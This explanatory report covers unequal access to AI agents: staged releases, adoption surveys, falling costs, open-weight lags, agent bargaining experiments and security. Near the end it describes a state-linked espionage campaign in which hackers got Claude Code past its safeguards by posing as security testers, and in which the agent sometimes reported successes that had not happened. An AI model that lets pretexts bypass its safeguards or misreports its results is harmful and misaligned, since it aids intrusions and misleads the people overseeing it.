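Employees of the leading AI companies get access first. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. In one case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

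Not every unreleased model is a large advance. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for coding, agentic work and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that the improvement was not comparable to the previous big jump earlier that year. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell.

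AI companies also use agents in far greater numbers than most of their customers could. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). An agent's hour may be worth less than a person's, and somebody has to check the results. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. So far, few other workplaces have more agents than their employees can supervise.

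### Partners, subscribers and everyone else

Chosen partners get access after employees do. In a staged release, a company gives a model to selected users first and to the public later or never. OpenAI gave Sol, a model for long coding and research jobs, to trusted partners and a few other organizations before releasing it more widely. Anthropic sells a model called Fable to the public but restricts Mythos, a more powerful one, to a small number of organizations. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it would soon release its next model, Astra, broadly, but would at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities.

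AI companies have safety reasons to stage releases, since the same abilities can help defend a computer system or break into it. But a company that does this also decides which competing firms get a better tool first, and it may not have to explain its choice.

Governments can also change the order in which people get access. In June 2026 Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under US export controls, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. One government's decision cut off users in other countries, as Britain's restrictions on telegrams did during the Boer War. Such an interruption probably does the most harm to people who have no other way to get the work done, and Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer resources to depend more on their agents.

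Some of Donald Trump's allies in the technology industry disagreed that summer about how much say the government should have over access. Investors and executives who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." But Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, pointed out that companies could game the tests if the rules relied on test scores.

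Paying subscribers come next. By mid-2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and more than 50 million, or about one in eighteen, paid for it. Axios estimates that only a fraction of subscribers run coding agents. The rest mostly use a chatbot to look things up, and many people encounter AI only in search results or customer service.

### Counting users

Surveys give very different figures for how many Americans use AI, partly because they count different things. The Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher share for use in the past week alone. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* counts only people who use AI at least six days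 a week. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarizes Census Bureau data on whole households.

| What the survey counted | Share of US adults | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months (USAFacts) | 57% | June 2025 |
| Uses chatbots (TechSpot) | 49% | Reported June 2026 |
| Used a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson) | 65% | May 2026 |
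| Uses AI at least six days a week (Edelman) | 19% | August 2026 |

The share of people who used a language model in the past week can't be larger than the share who use chatbots at all, so at least one of these surveys must be inaccurate, or people understood the questions differently. The trend is clearer than the exact level of use. Edelman's figure more than doubled in five months, from 8 percent in March.

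None of these figures distinguishes agent use from chatbot use. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe every morning counts as a near-daily user, but a programmer who leaves ten agents running from Monday to Friday does not.

Richer people are more likely to use AI. In the Census survey, 40 percent of households with incomes under $25,000 had used it, compared with 77 percent of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. This probably overstates the difference between individuals, because richer households tend to have more people, and a household counts if any member has used AI. Two-thirds of employed people reported AI use in their household, compared with 44 percent of those without a job.

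Jobs also help explain where people use AI. Anthropic (2026) found more use of Claude in American states with more computer and mathematical professionals. Use per person was becoming more similar across states, and at the rate Anthropic measured, it would be equal in two to five years.

Use varies much more between countries. In Anthropic's 2025 data, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times as much. Indonesia's figure was 0.36, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2, so Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much per person as Nigeria. India is still one of the five countries that use Claude most in total, so a large country can have many capable users even if most of its people don't have the technology.

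The gap between countries then widened slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45 to 48 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic had already warned that the benefits might "concentrate in already-rich regions," Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports.

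*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's claim that national income explains most of the pattern. The data also cover only Anthropic's products, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model will appear to lag in AI adoption whatever its income.

### How fast the price falls

Money buys a lead in AI partly because new abilities are expensive at first. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

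With a steady fall in price, it is possible to estimate how long someone with less money has to wait. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, and one user can spend R times as much on a task as another, the second user waits

t = ln R / ln f

years before being able to afford the same thing. Suppose a company can spend $1,000 on a task and an individual only $20. R is 50, and with f at 13 the individual waits about a year and a half. For a brand-new ability the wait would be closer to a year, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, and slow to a rate of 4.7-fold after two years.

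Other measures show costs falling at quite different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another. The cost of answering exam questions is also easier to measure than the cost of finishing a job. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes failed attempts and a person to check the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, which they could stop doing.

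As computing gets cheaper, the number of agents someone has matters more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That would be about one for every four people, but the agents would go to whoever pays for them.

### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main way that people outside the leading companies catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each major open-weight release came after the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. The shortest lag was 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on November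 4, 2026.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag also depends on the skill tested. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind proprietary ones by comparing the length of the jobs each can do, based on how long a person would take. The best proprietary models could handle jobs about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast is doubtful because following a leader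 is easier than overtaking one, and because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software.

A good score does not guarantee that people can do much with a model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

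All these lags leave out private models, as Raschka notes. If a company's staff use a model for three months before its release, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the staff have a six-month lead over people who rely on open weights.

Free weights also don't come with the computers to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that can run on a single consumer graphics card are up to a year behind the best. China has the leading open-weight model but may be much further behind in how many agents it can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a Huawei AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. The difference is very large, although comparing two data centers doesn't measure the gap in total capacity between the two countries.

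### Slow adoption, or a lead that keeps renewing itself

A head start of a few months may not matter much if it takes years to put a new model to good use, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI itself, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Products spread only as fast as people, organizations and laws can change. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to rearrange their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

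According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, language models could in theory do 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative ones, but people use Claude for far fewer of them. The models may also be less ready for real work than their test scores suggest. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six of them, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

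The opposite view is that whoever is ahead stays ahead or pulls further ahead. Even if each model leads for only three months, a company that always has the newest model stays three months ahead. AI companies can also use their agents to build the next model. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic's data also suggest that people get better at using AI with practice, which would give those who start early an advantage with each new model. But people who are good with computers also tend to start early, so some of their advantage may come from skills they already had.

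Slow adoption would not necessarily reduce the inequality agents cause, because it lengthens the first users' lead, as in Bass's model. If most firms need ten years to reorganize around agents, the few that manage it in two have an eight-year lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives good reason to expect smaller gains for the economy in any one year, but it does little to show that those gains will be evenly shared.

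How much a three-month lead matters also depends on the job. The shop owner with the tax problem needs an agent that can fix it, and last year's agent may be good enough. But a firm whose agent negotiates with a rival's agent needs the better of the two, much as a trading firm needs to be faster than its competitors.

### Ways to widen access

Governments have helped people catch up with a technology before. In 1930 nearly 90 percent of American city homes had electricity but only about 10 percent of farms did, because running wires to scattered customers was unprofitable. Closing the gap took years of federal loans. Price and know-how are more often the obstacles with agents, which need no new wires in most rich countries. AI companies helped raise $500 million in June 2026 for a program to retrain American workers, and the Labor Department has published a plan for teaching basic AI skills.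 Axios doubts that basic lessons can make up for the hundreds of hours heavy users have spent on trial and error.

A more ambitious proposal is for the state to guarantee everyone an agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency," under which a decent agent counts as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever else they want from life. The government could run its own agent or pay for people to use private ones.

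If the price falls 13-fold a year, a government could offer the public agents that match last year's best performance for about 8 percent of what it cost then. Such an agent would be a great help with filling in forms or claiming benefits, but less help to a tenant negotiating with a landlord who has a newer one. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a single public supplier could leave everyone dependent on it and weaken competition. A public supplier could also favour some users, as Britain's Post Office did when it made telegrams cheap for the public but gave the stock exchanges better access.

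Open weights avoid some of this dependence, because no company or government can switch off a model that people have downloaded. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Open models can also cost less. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best proprietary one at 60 percent of the price. But well-resourced organizations have the engineers and computers to get the most from open models, and nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

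Interoperability rules would give more agents access to the tools they need. An agent that arranges deliveries is useless if the delivery company's system accepts only the company's own agent. Western Union kept rivals out with exclusive rights to run wires along railways, and the owners of payment systems, software platforms and databases could similarly shut out other people's agents. Common standards would make that harder and let users change suppliers without losing their connections. They would not help someone who can afford only one agent against an opponent with a thousand. Sharp and colleagues mention capping the power of agents and redistributing computing capacity, but warn that these measures could hold back innovation and take resources from projects that benefit everyone.

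None of these measures would give the public the models that companies keep for themselves. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think future frontier models should stay internal for safety reasons. Mills describes a compromise in which the companies would sell products built on such models, for example in science and mathematics, without releasing the models. Outsiders would get some of the benefit, but the companies would still decide what the products could do and who could buy them.

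## What early users of AI agents have gained so far

When two agents bargain over a price, every dollar one user gains comes from the other, so the value of a better agent is fairly easy to measure. It is harder to measure how much agents add to people's work, and harder still to determine who gets the money from that added work.

### Bargaining between agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without human help. The researchers held four parallel runs of the market. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees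 exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the better model earned sellers about 13 percent more and saved buyers about 12 percent. Opus users also made about two more deals each.

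In one case, an agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 when it ran on Opus, but sold it to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku. Suppose the bike was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. A sale at any price in between would make them $50 better off in total. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15. Using Opus instead of Haiku shifts $27 from the buyer to the seller without increasing the total, so the seller's extra gain is purely positional. Opus users also made more deals, and those extra deals are different because both sides can benefit from a sale.

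The employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker model. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. People would probably look harder at the sale of a house than at these deals, which were for cheap items and mostly never took place.

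In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining over more expensive goods. They gave nine models the real retail prices of cars, electronics and houses. Each model bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. With 50 products and five buyer budgets, this comes to about 20,000 negotiations.

To estimate what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which several pairs of models had all reached a deal. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model for the time, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than a buyer with DeepSeek-R1 did. Sellers with weaker models accepted 7 to 14 percent less. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lost earnings, but the figures measure price, and profit would fall by a much larger percentage. A shop that pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead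 of $100 gets a 14 percent lower price but makes 70 percent less profit.

Weaker models also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest, went over its buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases. Some buyers' agents told the seller the buyer's budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. No real customers took part, so the experiment cannot show whether customers would have noticed these mistakes.

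A more capable model doesn't always bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually got more of the gains from the deal. This did not hold between models from different companies, and Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19 percent of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

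### The same agent in different hands

In *Agentic Interactions*, the economist Alex Imas and colleagues Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. Everyone used the same model, which let the researchers compare the people using it. A seller who failed to reach a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents was bargaining over the $4,000 difference. People could test their instructions as often as they liked, and those whose agents did better earned more.

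When AI agents bargained for people, about 73 percent of the variation in results depended on who had written the agents' instructions, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas. Changing the model made little difference. Results also varied somewhat more than when people bargained for themselves. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated customers, reports that about 35 percent of deals between people split the $4,000 at stake equally, compared with 14 percent of deals between agents.

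Anthropic found nearly the opposite. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did no better than those who asked them to be nice, once the researchers accounted for the hard bargainers' higher asking prices. The two experiments may have had different results because of how people gave their instructions. Anthropic's employees had a chat of less than ten minutes, which Claude turned into instructions. People in the Camry experiment wrote a whole strategy themselves, so they had more room to do it well or badly.

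Other evidence favors Imas and colleagues. Liang and Xu told each agent in their experiment how patient to be, and those instructions accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the gains were split. A user with good instructions could therefore beat one with a newer model. Imas and colleagues call the skill of writing such instructions "machine fluency." Early users have had more practice, but a newcomer could copy good instructions in a few seconds.

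In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect agents to give people who can't afford lawyers and brokers some of the help that the rich get from them, such as challenging an unfair charge. But websites can block agents, and several large sites forbid them in their terms of service. A preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent may need the website's permission as well as the user's. A shop could then keep customers' agents out while using its own agents to set prices.

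### Do beginners still gain the most?

Studies of AI assistants gave economists some hope that AI would make workers more equal. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who got a tool that suggested what to say. According to *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026), productivity rose by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The tool had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it passed on some of their know-how.

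*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, describes a similar result outside a company. The researchers gave 1,174 adults a business problem and let a random selection use an AI assistant. As Leigh reports, the productivity gap between more and less educated people was about three-quarters smaller with AI. A sizable gap returned when the researchers took the assistant away, though the less educated group kept part of its gain.

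Small-business owners in Kenya had less equal results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while struggling owners did 8 to 10 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A shop owner has to decide which problem to work on and whether the advice suits the shop, while a support worker only has to decide whether to send a suggested reply.

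Someone using an agent is more like the shop owner, because the agent does the work and the user has to choose the job and judge the result. Most of the famous productivity studies tested assistants rather than agents, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out, so they can't show whether beginners still catch up when they use agents.

The first studies of agents suggest that experience matters more with them than with older tools. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarizes a study of a coding agent by Suproteem Sarkar. Organizations with the agent added finished code to their projects 39 percent more often than those without it, without having to undo more of it later. Programmers with an extra 6.6 years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6 percent more often, whereas beginners accepted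 more code from older autocomplete tools. Experienced programmers may be better at telling an agent what they want, though accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean they benefit more from it.

Experts may also be better at catching an agent's mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who left more to the agent finished more of the test, but more of their answers were invalid. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked each one, so they finished less. An employer who counted only completed work would have preferred the people who made more mistakes. The study is small, but it suggests why agents could help beginners produce more without helping them produce reliable work.

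Among companies, the strongest may gain the most. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were taught how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups that were taught this found 44 percent more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The biggest gains were at the very top, and a few large winners can raise an average a great deal. If nine firms have revenue of $100,000 each and a tenth grows from $1 million to $2.7 million, average revenue rises 1.9-fold even though the other nine did not grow at all.

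The startup experiment is also the best evidence that knowing how to use AI can be worth more than having access to it, since firms in both groups could buy the same tools. Latecomers could learn the same lessons from a short course if early users are willing to share them.

### Faster work and finished products

Software companies have used agents longest, and their programmers write far more code than before. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 programmers. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes they made by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent. According to MIT Sloan, people still had to review the changes and launch the products, and that work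 did not speed up as much.

Suppose a programmer spends 40 hours on a product, 16 of them writing code and 24 on everything else. If an agent makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 16 hours shrink to about 6, and the whole product takes about 30. The programmer can then finish only about a third more products in the same time, because the other 24 hours of work haven't changed.

More code can also mean more maintenance. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up projects only where programmers had not used AI tools before, but made the code more complex whether or not they had. Some of the early gain may therefore be lost later to maintenance.

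People's impressions are a poor guide to how much they have gained. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. METR thinks the tools probably do speed programmers up now, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

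Employees of AI companies use agents most heavily, but we know little about what they gain from it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Lawyers and other legal staff generated 13 times as much. These figures count everything the AI wrote, whether or not anyone read it or found it useful.

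### Selling an agent's work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what an agent can earn. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Anthropic's older Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

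Suppose a freelancer hands an agent 100 such projects at $200 each. With the best agent available in October 2025, the freelancer would have earned about $500. The same projects would earn $4,200 with Opus 5.5 and about $8,300 with Fable 5.2. Getting the better agent a few weeks earlier could therefore be worth thousands of dollars to one person, and much more to a company that can run thousands of projects at once.

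The freelancer still has to find out which 41 results are good enough, and redo the other 59 or return the money. At half an hour each, checking all 100 would take 50 hours. Clients will also pay $200 only while they expect a person to do the work. Once they know that an agent can make their product video for a few dollars, they will run the agent themselves or pay much less. The gain then passes from the freelancer to the client, much as faster news of cotton prices probably benefited growers and mills more than merchants in the end.

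An agent that can complete these projects cannot necessarily do a whole job, as Epoch AI found when it tried six models on its own work. A freelance project comes with written instructions and a clear end, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing.

### Selling a forecast

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the Cup before. In a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots effectively tied. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

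A shop owner wondering whether a tariff will go up can now get an AI forecast about as good as a professional panel's for very little money. Large companies could already hire such a panel, so in this respect AI narrows the gap between small businesses and large ones.

Getting rich from a forecast is much harder. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and an early user's agent correctly puts the chance at 55 percent. The user can buy 2,000 contracts for $1,000, with an expected profit of $100. But if many other people have equally good agents, they buy too, until the price reaches 55 cents and the expected profit is gone. The same was true of early news in Hirshleifer's corn example. The Metaculus contests compared bots with people, not market prices, so they do not show that anyone could make money this way.

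### Who has made money from AI

A company can gain a lot from agents while its rivals don't have them. Suppose ten accounting firms could each pay $5,000 a year for agents that save them $50,000 of work. If only one firm buys them, it comes out $45,000 ahead. Once all ten have agents, they compete by cutting their fees, and most of the saving goes to their clients. The company selling the agents then collects $50,000 a year instead of $5,000.

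Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Customers' money is passing through Anthropic to the companies that own chips and data centers.

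Chip makers' profits have been more certain. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made about $73 billion on sales of about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It sells to nearly all the leading AI companies, so it does not need to guess which will win. In Teece's terms, it owns the complementary asset that these companies need.

Investors and employees gain when their shares rise in value, even if the AI company has never made a profit. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. They also had the best agents before anyone else, but they made this money by owning shares. A secretary with OpenAI shares could have become rich without any interest in coding, while a brilliant user without shares would have made nothing from the sale. Share prices can also fall, as Jane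 Street found in July 2026.

Few companies report large profits from using AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI may not yet have helped most companies much, or it may have helped them but competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. The survey results fit either explanation. They also cover all uses of AI, so a few early users of agents could be doing very well without affecting the total.

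Meanwhile, workers' share of American income has fallen. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of the total in the third quarter of 2026. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees got less than half.

Leigh explains how AI could contribute to this even if it makes wages more equal. When software takes over a task, some of the money that used to pay a worker goes to the software's owner instead. Suppose two workers earn $40,000 and $80,000, and an investor earns $200,000. AI raises the first worker's pay to $50,000 and the investor's income to $300,000. The better-paid worker now earns 1.6 times as much as the other instead of twice as much, but the investor's income has risen from 3.3 to 4.6 times the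 workers' average. Leigh also warns that every other business could end up having to pay a few AI companies for access to their technology.

It is too early to blame AI for most of the fall in workers' share of income, which was already declining in the early 2000s, long before AI agents existed. A one-point fall in that share amounts to more than $300 billion a year in the United States. That is over four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and Anthropic is not making a profit. The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Leigh cites signs that American companies whose work is exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people, but a similar decline in Denmark did not come from the firms that had adopted chatbots.

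## Security when attackers and defenders get AI agents at different times

An AI agent that can find out why an online shop charges sales tax twice can also find a vulnerability, such as a mistake in the shop's software that would let a stranger copy customers' details. If the shop gets the agent first, it can fix the vulnerability before anyone abuses it, but criminals who get the agent first can steal the data before the shop knows anything is wrong.

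### Finding a flaw is only the first step

After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a fix, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Attackers can use the flaw on any computer that doesn't yet have the patch.

Suppose defenders get a new model 90 days before attackers do, and use it to find 1,000 flaws in software that 10,000 organizations run. By day 90, 60 percent of the organizations have installed the fixes. Attackers then get the same model, find the same flaws, and can still exploit them at the other 4,000 organizations.

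If organizations keep installing fixes at the same pace, 16 percent are still exposed on day 180. If they had worked twice as fast from the start, only 16 percent would have been exposed on day 90, when attackers got the model. Doubling the defenders' lead to 180 days would leave the same share exposed when attackers got it, but faster installation is better because the remaining organizations also catch up sooner. Moody's, a credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that real organizations typically take three months to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

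A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn these public clues into working attacks. Attackers then don't need a model that can find the flaw on its own, so the defenders' real lead may be shorter than 90 days.

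### Does more AI help attackers or defenders?

The relative ease of attacking and defending is called the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. In their model, a program has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

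A × (N − D)/N

useful flaws, as long as neither side looks for more flaws than exist. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because each side finds a small random sample of the flaws and the two samples rarely overlap. Further investment helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because an army can go around it, as the Germans went around France's Maginot Line in 1940, but a complete wall is much harder to overcome.

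The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If the defender finds eight of the ten flaws but has fixed four, an attacker who also finds eight can use 4.8 on average, three times as many as in the table. If both sides find all ten and the defender has fixed half, the attacker can use five. Better tools for finding flaws therefore don't eventually favor the defender unless the defender also fixes flaws faster.

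Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that programmers add no new flaws and that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous because some considerations favor attackers and others favor defenders.

The model also matters little to a defender who does not invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses and points out that an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

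*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which a defender may start with an advantage and lose it by spending more on AI. Attackers can use their own AI to weaken AI defenses, so a defender who relies more on those defenses has more to lose. The first model seems to suit fixing flaws, since a flaw usually stays fixed. The second seems to suit programs that watch a network for intruders, since attackers can keep learning how to fool them.

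The relative speed of attackers and defenders also matters. Suppose an intruder has to get past ten defenses and has an even chance of passing each one before somebody notices. The chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If AI lets the intruder work twice as fast, the chance at each defense rises to two-thirds, and the chance of passing all ten rises to about 1 in 58. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a contest of this kind and finds that small changes in relative speed matter as much as enormous changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can regain some time by slowing everyone down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

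### A spying campaign with a public product

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They broke into only a few, and the agent sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

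These hackers used a product that anyone could buy, without early access, and got around its safeguards by pretending they were testing their clients' security. But the model ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts. It could not have done either if they had downloaded an open-weight model.

### Giving defenders the model first

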